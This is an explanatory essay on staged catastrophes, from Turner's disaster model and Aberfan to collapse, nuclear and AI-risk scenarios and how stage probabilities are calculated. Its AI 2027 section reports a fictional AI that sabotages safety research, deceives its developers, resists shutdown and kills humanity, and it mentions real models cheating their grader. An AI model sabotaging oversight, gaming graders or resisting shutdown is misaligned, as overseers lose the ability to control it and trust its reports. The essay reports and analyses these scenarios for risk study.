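# Staged catastrophes: how slow collapses unfold, where they can be stopped, and what history shows

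## What makes a catastrophe a staged one?

A staged catastrophe is a disaster that passes through several distinct phases on the way to its worst harm, and people may still be able to halt or reverse it at each one. Epidemics, famines, financial collapses and slides into dictatorship often take this form, and a collapse of civilisation might too. Since the 1970s, sociologists who study accidents have traced how mines, railways and spacecraft fail after long periods of small, uncorrected errors. Researchers who study global catastrophes, which could kill a large part of humanity or end its prospects, have more often sorted dangers by their outcomes. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, argues that researchers should study more closely how hazards escalate. It suggests that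 this could reveal "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or stop a disaster while it is still growing.

### The basic terms

An imaginary epidemic can introduce the vocabulary. A new infection appears in one town. If health workers trace and isolate everyone the first patients met, the outbreak ends there. If they fail, the disease spreads across the country too fast for them to trace, and the government has to reduce contact between people in general or vaccinate them. If that fails too, most people catch the disease, and only treatment can prevent mass deaths.

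The local cluster, the national spread and the mass illness are each a *stage*, a distinguishable phase of a worsening process, defined by what the process has already damaged and what people can still do. A *correction* is an action or event that halts or reverses the process at a given stage. It need not be deliberate, so a change of season that stops transmission counts, just as a vaccine does. The *pass probability* of a stage is the chance that a process that reaches the stage gets through it uncorrected. If health teams contained seven of ten comparable clusters, the pass probability of the cluster stage is about 0.3. Any estimate for national spread has to rest on the three outbreaks that escaped, because the other seven never reached that stage.

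A *window* is the period during which a particular correction is still possible. The window for contact tracing closes when cases multiply faster than tracers can follow them. The one for vaccination may open only months later, once factories have made the doses, and in between there may be little anyone can do. The *point of no return* is the moment after which the people affected can no longer stop the process, and it often comes well before the worst harm. If so many nurses, drivers and factory workers are ill that nobody can make or deliver medicine, most of the deaths may still be weeks away, but the country has already lost the response capacity (the ability to notice a threat, decide, coordinate and act) that could have prevented them.

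### Sudden blows, slow processes and final losses

A large asteroid impact is the usual contrast with a staged catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues distinguish events that could cause human extinction directly, such as an asteroid impact, from events that begin a cascade, such as a nuclear war that blocks out sunlight and disrupts food production around the world. Of the three defence layers (prevention, response and resilience), only prevention can work against a big enough asteroid, which has to be found and deflected before it arrives. After a nuclear war begins, the combatants might still stop firing, governments might share out food stocks, and farmers might switch to hardier crops. If one of these efforts fails, the others may still limit the harm. Whether a catastrophe is staged depends on how events unfold, not on the type of hazard. A smaller asteroid that darkened the sky without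 killing everyone at once would disrupt the food supply in a similar cascade to the one a nuclear war would start.

A process can be slow, staged or reversible without being either of the other two, though the three are easy to confuse.

The number of stages in a catastrophe depends on how often the damage and the available corrections change, not on how long it lasts. *PFAS Contamination and the Impacts of Environmental Turbulence*, a study of pollution by a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, describes a disaster with no single rupture, in which communities recognise long exposure late and gradually. Such a process can run for decades without a clear boundary between phases. But a nuclear crisis could escalate within a day from a border clash to a limited strike to a general exchange, with a decision to make at each step. A slow process that can be corrected only during one early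 period gives people one chance, even if it lasts for decades.

Reversibility concerns what remains possible afterwards. In *Existential risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates "endurable" risks, which victims can recover from or learn to cope with, from "terminal" ones, which kill them or permanently cripple their prospects. The speed of a catastrophe does not determine whether it is reversible. The 1995 Kobe earthquake was over too quickly for anyone to act while it lasted, as *Mental Health Services Required after Disasters* notes, yet the city recovered. The extinction of a species is permanent even if its decline takes a century.

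The gravest irreversible case is an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a lasting dystopia. Recovery can still be possible after a *global catastrophe*. Stauffer and colleagues use a threshold of one tenth of the world's population, which they concede is arbitrary. By their figures, COVID-19 killed around 0.1 per cent.

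The definition of existential catastrophe is not settled in detail. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether to judge by how events actually turn out or by the prospects that remain at the time. The choice affects when we date a staged catastrophe. If we judge by prospects, it may already have happened at the point of no return, while most of its victims are still alive.

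### Turner's model of man-made disasters

The classic account of a disaster that builds up unseen comes from the British sociologist Barry Turner. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the public inquiries into three accidents: the slide of a colliery waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, a collision between a train and a road transporter at Hixon in 1968, and a fire at a holiday centre on the Isle of Man in 1973. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on 84 accident reports. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a Norwegian survey of accident theories, notes that in all three main cases several organisations were each handling part of one large safety problem. Turner's model has six stages, and Aberfan illustrates all of them.

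The process begins from a *notionally normal starting point*, where people hold beliefs about hazards that are accurate enough to live by and follow precautions that law and custom treat as sufficient. At Aberfan, hardly anyone in authority thought a sliding tip could reach the houses. The vast majority of witnesses at the later inquiry denied that the possibility had occurred to them, according to the American Geophysical Union's blog (AGU, 2016).

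During the *incubation period*, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate, and people overlook or misread them. *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009) lists what had accumulated at Aberfan. The tip complex had slid in 1944 and again in 1963. Tip no. 7 stood on springs shown on the Ordnance Survey map. The local council had complained in writing of the danger from slurry behind the Pantglas schools. The National Coal Board, which owned the tips, had no policy on tipping. The two area engineers responsible were feuding, and neither inspected the tip.

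A *precipitating event* then exposes what incubation has built up. For tip no. 7, this happened at 9.15 on the morning of 21 October 1966, when the tip began to move. Turner argued, in a passage reprinted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, that so many predisposing factors have usually gathered by this time that the nature of the last error hardly matters. Removing one possible trigger therefore corrects very little, because the accumulated conditions remain and another trigger can expose them.

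*Onset* is the direct harm. About 100,000 tons of liquefied waste came down the hillside too fast for anyone to outrun, killing 144 people, including 109 children at the junior school. According to a University of Oxford account of the disaster, a telephone warning would not have saved lives. The point of no return therefore came no later than the tip's first movement, but for years before that it had been possible to move the waste or close the school.

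In the *rescue and salvage* stage, people respond at once and quickly revise their understanding of what happened. Lord Robens, the Coal Board's chairman, arrived 36 hours after the slide and blamed a spring under the tip, which he said had been unknown. Villagers who had known about the spring all their lives contradicted him.

People revise the beliefs and precautions they started with only in the last stage, *full cultural readjustment*. In August 1967, a tribunal placed all the blame on the Coal Board. The law had not required anyone to report the slide as an accident, because no colliery workers had died. Legislators closed that gap, and a new framework for workplace safety followed in 1974.

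The revised beliefs become the next "normal" starting point, so a shallow revision leaves the conditions for another incubation in place. *Complex learning* (Choularton, 2001) illustrates the difference between shallow and deeper revision with the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that ran onto a reef in Alaska in 1989. A warning buoy above the reef would have dealt with the immediate cause, but a deeper revision would have required asking why operators had stopped using tugs to guide tankers out of the sound. The essay *The Failure of Foresight* (2022) recounts Turner's warning that inquiries tend to solve the well-defined problem revealed by the disaster rather than the confused one people faced beforehand.

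Rescue and readjustment both require survivors with working institutions. Extinction rules out both, and an unrecoverable collapse may leave nobody able to use the lesson. For these outcomes, people have to revise their beliefs during incubation.

### Why the longest stage is the hardest to see

At Aberfan, 22 years passed between the first recorded slide and the disaster, and the onset was over almost at once. Incubation offers the most time to act because the harm has not yet arrived and precautions can still change. It is also the stage when people perceive the danger least, partly by definition, since Turner counted as incubation only events that people had missed or misunderstood. When someone recognizes such events and acts, no disaster follows and there is usually no inquiry. The informative part of Turner's work is his explanation of why people fail to see the danger.

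He sorted the reasons into four groups. Rigid beliefs lead people to dismiss complaints from outsiders, or to focus on a "decoy", a lesser problem that hides the greater one. In complex work, the relevant facts are scattered among people who never put them together. Rules fall out of date, and breaking them comes to seem normal. People also play down a danger as it emerges because they do not like to fear the worst.

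A run of good results makes this worse. Two trains collided at Åsta in Norway in January 2000, on a line without automatic train control, a system that would probably have stopped one of them. According to SINTEF, the state railway's own policy had called for the system on such lines by 1995, but managers repeatedly moved the money elsewhere. The traffic safety manager raised the matter at two top management meetings in 1995 and in memos in 1996 and 1997. Senior managers meanwhile took comfort from a long decline in fatal accidents, which ended in two very good years. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which applies this line of research to AI, describes the mistake of treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety as false assurance from prior success. Accident-free years are weak evidence of safety because a railway that is incubating a disaster will also have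 them until the disaster happens.

The Åsta case also fits Turner's finding, which SINTEF counts as an important contribution, that someone nearly always knows of the danger during incubation. The failure is that this knowledge does not lead to a decision to act. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, describes two ways this happens. At Barings, the London merchant bank, an internal audit in mid-1994 recommended that the trader Nick Leeson no longer control both the trading and the back office in Singapore. Senior executives saw the report and did nothing, and by February 1995 his losses had bankrupted the bank. After foam struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* at launch in 2003, staff asked three times for images of the damage, but managers turned down all three requests, in part because they had not come through the proper channels. The Barings executives discounted a warning,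 while the shuttle staff took theirs seriously but could not get the organisation to respond, so more information would not have been enough in either case.

Some of this pattern may be a product of hindsight. SINTEF asks whether anyone could have told a decoy from a true warning before the accident. If not, the distinction is of little use to a safety manager. Downer (2010) goes further in *Anatomy of a disaster*, using the 1988 fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines jet to argue that some accidents involve no foreseeable error. The sample is also skewed because, as the sociologist Charles Perrow observed, accident investigations cover only the systems that failed and leave out similar ones that did not. Turner's 84 reports can therefore show how processes get through incubation, but they cannot yield a pass probability, because nobody counted the incubations that someone corrected in time.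 Turner saw the value of such a comparison and proposed studying near misses.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Stages are divisions an analyst makes in a continuous course of events. Choularton uses a five-stage version of the disaster cycle that combines normal beliefs and incubation into one "pre-conditional" stage. *Impact of Natural Disasters on Mental Health* describes a six-phase model from FEMA, the US emergency agency, that follows the feelings of an affected community, from heroic effort through a hopeful "honeymoon" to disillusionment. That division suits people who plan counselling, but it would be of little help to an engineer deciding when to move a waste tip.

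Some theorists distrust sharp divisions altogether. In *Disaster Incubation*, Chris Ansell reports that the safety researcher Sidney Dekker finds Turner's model too mechanistic. Dekker argues that organisations drift away from safe practice as they adapt to competing demands. If he is right, a boundary is a working convention and should be judged by how useful it is. Three tests help to judge this.

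A boundary should be *observable*, so that people can tell at the time that the process has crossed it. Turner's model is weakest here, because people can identify the start of incubation only in retrospect. Mike Lauder, who builds on Turner's theory, places the precipitating event at the moment when control is lost, and finds that it is hard to identify because it is hard to tell normal from abnormal. An analyst can sometimes use a visible sign instead. In the epidemic, the first patient whose infection nobody can trace to a known case is a fair sign that the disease has left the cluster.

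The boundaries should also be *ordered*, so that each stage follows the one before it in every course of events the model covers. The arrival of a vaccine fails this test because it may come before or after national spread, so it belongs in the model as a correction.

Finally, crossing a boundary should *change what people can do*. The hundred-thousandth infection is observable and always comes after the ten-thousandth, but doctors and ministers have the same options as before, so adding it as a stage would lengthen the model without making the country safer. The first untraceable case is a better boundary, because from then on isolating known contacts is no longer enough.

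Once the boundaries are set, an analyst can describe particular events within them. This produces a *scenario*, a description of a course of events, likely or not, that people use to examine what could happen and what they could do. A *theory of change* starts from an action and states how planners expect it to lead, step by step, to an intended result, and what they assume at each step. For the epidemic, the steps might be paying for district laboratories, identifying a strange infection within days, and reaching the first patients' contacts while there are still only a few dozen of them. One assumption is that a busy doctor will send off a sample from a patient who seems to have ordinary flu.

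## What staged scenarios have been worked out?

Researchers and essayists have written staged scenarios about economic collapse, nuclear war and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI). They range from a blog essay about bank failures to a month-by-month story about an AI company. Few of the scenarios list what could still stop the process at each stage and until when, but most give enough detail to work it out.

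### Orlov's five stages of collapse

The writer Dmitry Orlov proposed five stages of collapse during the American housing crisis, in *The Five Stages of Collapse* (2008), an essay on his blog ClubOrlov. He took the idea from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief, and his main historical example was the Soviet Union. Each stage begins when people lose faith in something they have relied on. Orlov thought this loss of faith usually comes fast, even though the physical decline may be gradual, because nobody wants to be the last to believe a lie.

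In *financial collapse*, people stop expecting the future to resemble the past, so lenders can no longer judge risk, banks fail and savings vanish. In *commercial collapse*, money loses its value or runs short, people hoard goods, and shops run out of necessities. In *political collapse*, official relief makes no difference and the government loses its legitimacy. In *social collapse*, the charities and local groups that stepped in to help run out of resources or quarrel. In *cultural collapse*, families break up and their members compete for food.

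Orlov described how the United States might stop the process at the early stages, and why he expected it to fail. During financial collapse, the government could let insolvent firms fail and feed the people they ruined, which would lead to a second Great Depression, but a stable one. He expected the government to lend more money instead, because it relied on borrowing too, and he thought this would lead to hyperinflation and cut off imports. During commercial collapse, the government could put returning troops to work on public projects and turn land around the cities back into farms, but foreign creditors would prevent this by insisting on austerity. Once political collapse threatened, domestic authorities would lack the resources and legitimacy to recover, so foreign peacekeepers and aid organisations would have to step in. Without them, local strongmen would fight over what was left, although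 in luckier places they might combine into a legitimate local government.

Orlov thinks small groups of related families could survive social collapse indefinitely. Cultural collapse would become likely only if people had been too isolated to form such groups or if hunger became widespread.

He said that trying to stop collapse at the financial or commercial stage would probably be "a dangerous waste of energy", and urged people to try to stop it at the political stage instead. The publisher New Society describes his 2013 book more hopefully, saying that the right responses to the first three kinds of collapse may prevent the social and cultural ones.

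The evidence for stopping points is better than the evidence for the sequence. By Orlov's account, Russia's decline stopped just past political collapse, after a period of ethnic mafias and some warlords. Most people kept their housing and access to food because the Soviet economy had not supplied these through markets. Iceland stopped at an earlier stage. *The Five Stages Of Collapse, By Dmitry Orlov*, a review on the website Resilience, recounts that the country let its failing financial companies go bankrupt. The United States rescued its banks after 2008, but the hyperinflation that was supposed to cause commercial collapse there did not follow. For cultural collapse, Orlov relied mainly on the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's portrait of the Ik of Uganda, which later researchers have disputed.

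Critics have also questioned the order of Orlov's stages, which work better as a list of things that can fail than as a fixed sequence. One reader commented under the original essay that extended families had been breaking down long before the banks did. Another pointed out that after Hurricane Katrina the authorities failed while residents looked after one another. The blog How to Save the World merges social and cultural collapse because its author expects them to arrive almost together. Orlov conceded part of this in a follow-up essay, republished by Resilience, in which he expected commercial and political collapse to overlap. By 2011 he was comparing the process to an avalanche instead of a waterfall.

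### A conventional war that turns nuclear

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) sketch a scenario with three phases. A conventional proxy war escalates until the combatants deliberately use nuclear weapons. Some people survive, but the destruction is so widespread that they never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Eventually they die out in a disaster that such a civilisation could easily have avoided. This last phase might take hundreds or thousands of years.

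During the conventional war, the correction is a settlement. The three researchers observe that in wars, as in other coordination failures, the parties do not reach outcomes that would be better for everyone. A settlement gets harder to reach as trust and communication break down.

The nuclear escalation is classed as a *leverage* risk, meaning that the damage grows enormously in one or a few steps. A few people in a chain of command can set off a nuclear war, so there are few chances to intervene. Blocking even one step would prevent much of the damage, so governments have to identify those steps and prepare for them in advance. After the exchange, civilisation can still recover unless survivors permanently lose some ability it needs.

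Cotton-Barratt and colleagues contrast this scenario with a nuclear war that starts from a false alarm and ends in a nuclear winter, when dust and smoke darken the sky and crops fail. Both scenarios center on nuclear war, but different interventions would help. A more reliable early-warning system might prevent the accidental war but do little to stop a deliberate escalation.

The 1999 Kargil war supports the first correction. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought and stopped without using nuclear weapons. No two states have exchanged nuclear strikes, so accounts of how such an exchange would unfold rest on models and exercises. Permanent collapse is the most speculative step, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call its likelihood an open question.

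*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim, 2024) turns five narratives into curves for 19 indicators, such as economic growth and trade. In one, "World war by 2075", a regional war begins in 2055 and leads within three months to financial collapse, nuclear winter and a steep fall in population. Undheim then combined the scenarios. The modelled world recovered within 25 years from any single catastrophe, but not from several close together. If three to five catastrophes even modestly worsened one another, the economy entered a decline that he describes as a path towards extinction.

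These results depend heavily on his narratives, since he chose the bends in the model's curves to match the events in each one. Most of the shocks slow economic growth instead of reversing it, and the model does not calculate deaths. It can show what follows if disasters compound, but it gives no independent evidence that they would.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also examines interacting harms. Kasirzadeh argues that most writing on existential risk from AI imagines a *decisive* event, such as a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) taking control. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

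She borrows her stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. Small disturbances begin in separate places, spread through the connections between economic, political and military systems, and then amplify one another until the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

In her worked example, "the perfect storm MISTER", the acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible by 2040. Criminals break into networked household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the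 world's wealth.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The attack is the precipitating event in Turner's terms, so the main chances for correction come before it, during the build-up. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. In her story, one economic correction, a universal basic income, fails politically because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. The chances to intervene shrink as society becomes less able to correct itself, and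 the blackout removes most of those that remain.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that societies have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That example shows that harm can spread fast, but not that recovery would fail, and most of those systems did recover. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie, so a regulator could not yet use the hypothesis to tell when it was nearly too late to act.

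Several parts of Kasirzadeh's scenario have real precedents. She cites the hacking of Greek opposition politicians' phones, and research on whether drug-design software could produce compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. There is less evidence for the links between the parts. She compares the spread of harm to a trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite an analysis that traced most very fast "mini flash crashes" to a single large order. She presents the convergence of all five harms in one crisis as a thought experiment.

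### Gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's scenario still needs a trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that could lead to a permanent loss of human control without one. The paper argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought to function. That need gives companies and governments a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI could replace people in nearly every role, that reason would disappear.

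The process has three stages. In the first, organisations adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and competitors that refuse fall behind. In the second, *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. In the third, *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, because AI-run activities outbid them for land and energy or because the state no longer needs them.

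The mechanism differs between the three systems:

- **The economy.** US workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If wages shrink, so does people's power as customers, and strikes lose their force when employers can use AI.
- **Culture.** Ideas have so far needed human hosts, so beliefs that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to die out. AI systems could produce and spread such ideas without that limit.
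- **The state.** Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and polices with machines has less reason to listen, and it no longer depends on soldiers who might refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep one another in check, because influence between them can run in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to shape both laws and public attitudes. Correcting a problem in one system can also move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects people's spending power, but it now supports its citizens instead of depending on them, and they lose one of their means of holding it to account. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they see and believe.

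They also consider the objection that people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it. They answer that economic growth and efficient public services could hide it, while the companies that gained from it would lobby against restrictions. To make the change visible, they suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

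The best evidence concerns states. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments that live on oil revenue are often less accountable to their citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions built beforehand can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens. Labour's share of US national income has stayed stable for over a century, so the economic part of the argument depends on a break with the past. There is no precedent for the final loss being permanent, because every government so far has needed people to run it.

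### AI 2027 and its branch point

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Its path to disaster has four stages. First, AI systems take over OpenBrain's programming and then its research. Second, by September 2027, this produces Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but has goals its developers did not intend. Third, the US government deploys OpenBrain's AI throughout the military and civil administration. Fourth, once there are enough robots to run industry without people, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

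The scenario branches before the wide deployment. OpenBrain's researchers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety research, which suggests the copies may have been sabotaging it. Probes of the model's internal activity also detect patterns linked to deception and takeover, but such probes give false alarms. The safety team wants to return to an older model. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee.

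The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 or keep going at almost full speed with extra training and monitoring. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee's members also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down, according to the scenario's summary.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers and questions the copies separately. Their answers contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. In the "race" ending, work continues, and the point of no return comes well before anyone dies, when officials rely on the AI so heavily that they are very unlikely to switch it off.

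The slowdown averts one danger but creates another by leaving a small committee in control of a superintelligence. The committee happens to use its power mostly well. Introducing the project's later work, Rodriguez and Cox call that outcome an irreversible concentration of power.

Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible. They found the hopeful ending harder to write because it had to start from the same difficult situation, and they do not recommend it as a plan. They compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

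*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant on the project's blog, changes two convenient assumptions in the original scenario. OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 is harder to shut down. One defence of the original ending is that a system could excel at AI research but be poor at company politics. If that is wrong, the last plausible chance to correct course is before the vote, while people can still refuse to give such a system control of the company's daily operations and computer security.

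The team has moved its dates both later and earlier. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

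In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. It includes a simple calculation based on Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He expected an automated coder to correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, it would reach 19 after a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, in spring 2028.

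These checks support the first stage, the automation of research. *AI 2027* also offers some evidence for the second stage, citing an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the system that graded them. The tracking doesn't test whether a committee would face such a choice or how it would vote. One of the political predictions, that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, was wrong. In 2026 the project also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the team would prefer to happen. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in this scenario the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of keeping the process reversible.

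### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | Stages | Speed | Visible warnings | Last plausible correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov's collapse | Five | No fixed timetable; sudden losses of trust within a slower decline | Bank failures, shortages, areas the authorities cannot enter | Families and small groups hold together during social collapse |
| Conventional war turning nuclear | Three | Fast escalation, then perhaps centuries of failed recovery | Open warfare | Survivors rebuild the abilities they have lost |
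| Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario | Four | Years of build-up, then a rapid cascade | Cyberattacks, job losses, distrust; hard to recognise as one process | Repair of weakened systems before the trigger |
| Gradual disempowerment | Three | Gradual, with no dates | Falling wage share, more decisions left to AI; prosperity may hide both | Action while states and companies still need people |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Four | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | Odd test results, a leaked memo | The committee's vote, or earlier if Agent-4 can resist shutdown |

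In all three AI scenarios, the last plausible chance to correct course comes before the worst harm is visible. People would have to act on test results or economic statistics that others could reasonably interpret differently.

### From stories to pathway models

Two recent papers propose ways to make such scenarios easier to check. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) says writers often discuss AI catastrophe vaguely, and breaks each risk into parts that safety engineers would recognise. For biological weapons, the *hazard*, or potential source of harm, is an AI model with the relevant capabilities. The *event*, which turns the hazard into harm, is the release of a pathogen, and the *consequence* is mass injury and death. A flowchart shows the steps between them, so that analysts can look for a measure to block each one.

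Chin also sorts six risks along seven dimensions, several of which help identify ways to reduce them. If the harm is intentional, AI companies can check who their customers are. If it is accidental, investigators can trace the causes of earlier failures. Another dimension separates first-order effects, such as mass unemployment caused by AI, from second-order effects, such as political breakdown provoked by that unemployment. Kasirzadeh's scenario relies heavily on second-order effects, which Chin says researchers often neglect.

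In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) focus on the transitions between steps. In their main sequence, an AI-related hazard has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, and intervention fails. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, recovery fails, and the outcome becomes existential. They describe gradual disempowerment separately: people hand important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each transition needs its own evidence or argument. By that standard, the record of oil states supports the part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about losing influence, but not the claim that people could never regain it.

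The two researchers also express the race between AI and its overseers as a *capability–control gap*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand for comparing the two, and a wider gap does not prove that control has become inadequate.

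Neither paper estimates how likely its sequences are. They are useful for finding the steps a catastrophe depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one of these steps lowers only the risk from that pathway, since other pathways may lead to the same outcome. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, better-protected power grids would stop the blackout, but a market crash might still cause the same collapse.

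## How is the chance of reaching the last stage calculated?

The chance that a staged catastrophe runs to its end is the product of the pass probabilities of all its stages. These probabilities are hard to estimate, because anyone judging a late stage has to imagine how well people would cope in a world where every earlier correction had failed.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this method for human extinction. In their model, a threat has to get past all three defence layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening at all, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. The probability that a particular threat causes extinction within some period, say by 2100, is

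p = c × g × e

- c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- g is the probability that the catastrophe then gets past response and becomes global, *given that* it has happened.
- e is the probability that the global catastrophe then gets past resilience and ends in extinction, *given that* it has become global.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance of such a release causing a serious outbreak by 2100, a 20 per cent chance that the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance that the catastrophe kills everyone. The chance of all three happening is then p = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

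To help people judge the three numbers, the model also puts each threat in three classes, one for how it gets past each layer.

The *origin* of a threat determines how it gets past prevention. A *natural* risk, such as an asteroid, needs no human cause. If a fairly small group triggers the harm, the risk is *unseen* when they do not know of the danger, an *accident* when they know of it but do not intend the harm, and *malicious* when they intend it. If the harm requires the actions of many people, it is a *latent* risk when they are unaware of the danger, as the users of asbestos once were, a *commons* risk when they know of it and carry on anyway, and a *conflict* when they set out to harm one another. The terrorists' virus is malicious, so c depends on how many people want to cause such harm and how easily they can learn to do it.

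The *scaling* class describes how the damage gets past efforts to respond. A *large* risk is already global before anyone can react. A *cascading* risk, unlike the leverage risk in the nuclear scenario, grows through many moderate steps. An epidemic is a cascading risk, so health authorities have several chances to slow it, and the early chances matter most.

The *endgame* is how a global catastrophe kills the last survivors. The threat might be everywhere people could live (a *ubiquity* risk), travel with them (*vector*), or involve someone deliberately hunting them down (*agency*). It could also kill indirectly, by ruining the environment people need (*habitat*) or removing an ability society cannot do without (*capability*). A virus is a vector risk, so to kill everyone it would have to reach submarine crews and isolated peoples.

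The number e is the chance that an engineered virus could kill everyone, given that it has already defeated the world's attempts to contain it. Viruses that get this far are unlikely to be typical. For example, a long incubation period lets a virus spread widely before anyone notices it, which helps it get past response. It also gives travellers time to carry the virus to remote places, which helps it get past resilience. An estimate of e based on typical viruses would therefore be too low.

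Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not analyse interactions between the layers. They point out, for example, that restricting traffic during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. The formula still holds when the layers interact, but a government that lowers g cannot assume that e will stay the same.

### Any number of stages

The same calculation works for a process with n stages. If q₁ is the pass probability of the first stage, q₂ that of the second, and so on, then

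P(last stage passed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Mathematicians call this the *chain rule* of probability. If 30 outbreaks in 100 escape their first town, and 6 of those 30 spread across the world, the chance of worldwide spread is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 in 100. The rule holds however closely the stages are connected, provided that each number is the probability of passing a stage after passing all the earlier ones.

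As a shortcut, people often estimate the probability of passing each stage separately and multiply the results. This gives the right answer only if the stages are *independent*, meaning that passing one stage doesn't change the probability of passing the next. If four independent stages each have a pass probability of 0.5, the chance of passing all four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

Now suppose that we do not know how well our institutions would perform in a crisis. In half of the possible worlds they are fragile, and a threat passes each stage with probability 0.8. In the other half they are sturdy, and it passes each stage with probability 0.2. The average for every stage is still 0.5, but the chance of passing all four is

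½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ = 0.2048 + 0.0008 = 0.2056

This is about 20.6 per cent, more than three times the first answer. Following 1,000 such worlds through the stages makes it easier to see why:

| | Fragile worlds where the threat continues | Sturdy worlds where it continues | Pass probability of the stage just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | – |
| After stage 1 | 400 | 100 | 0.50 |
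| After stage 2 | 320 | 20 | 0.68 |
| After stage 3 | 256 | 4 | 0.76 |
| After stage 4 | 205 | 1 | 0.79 |

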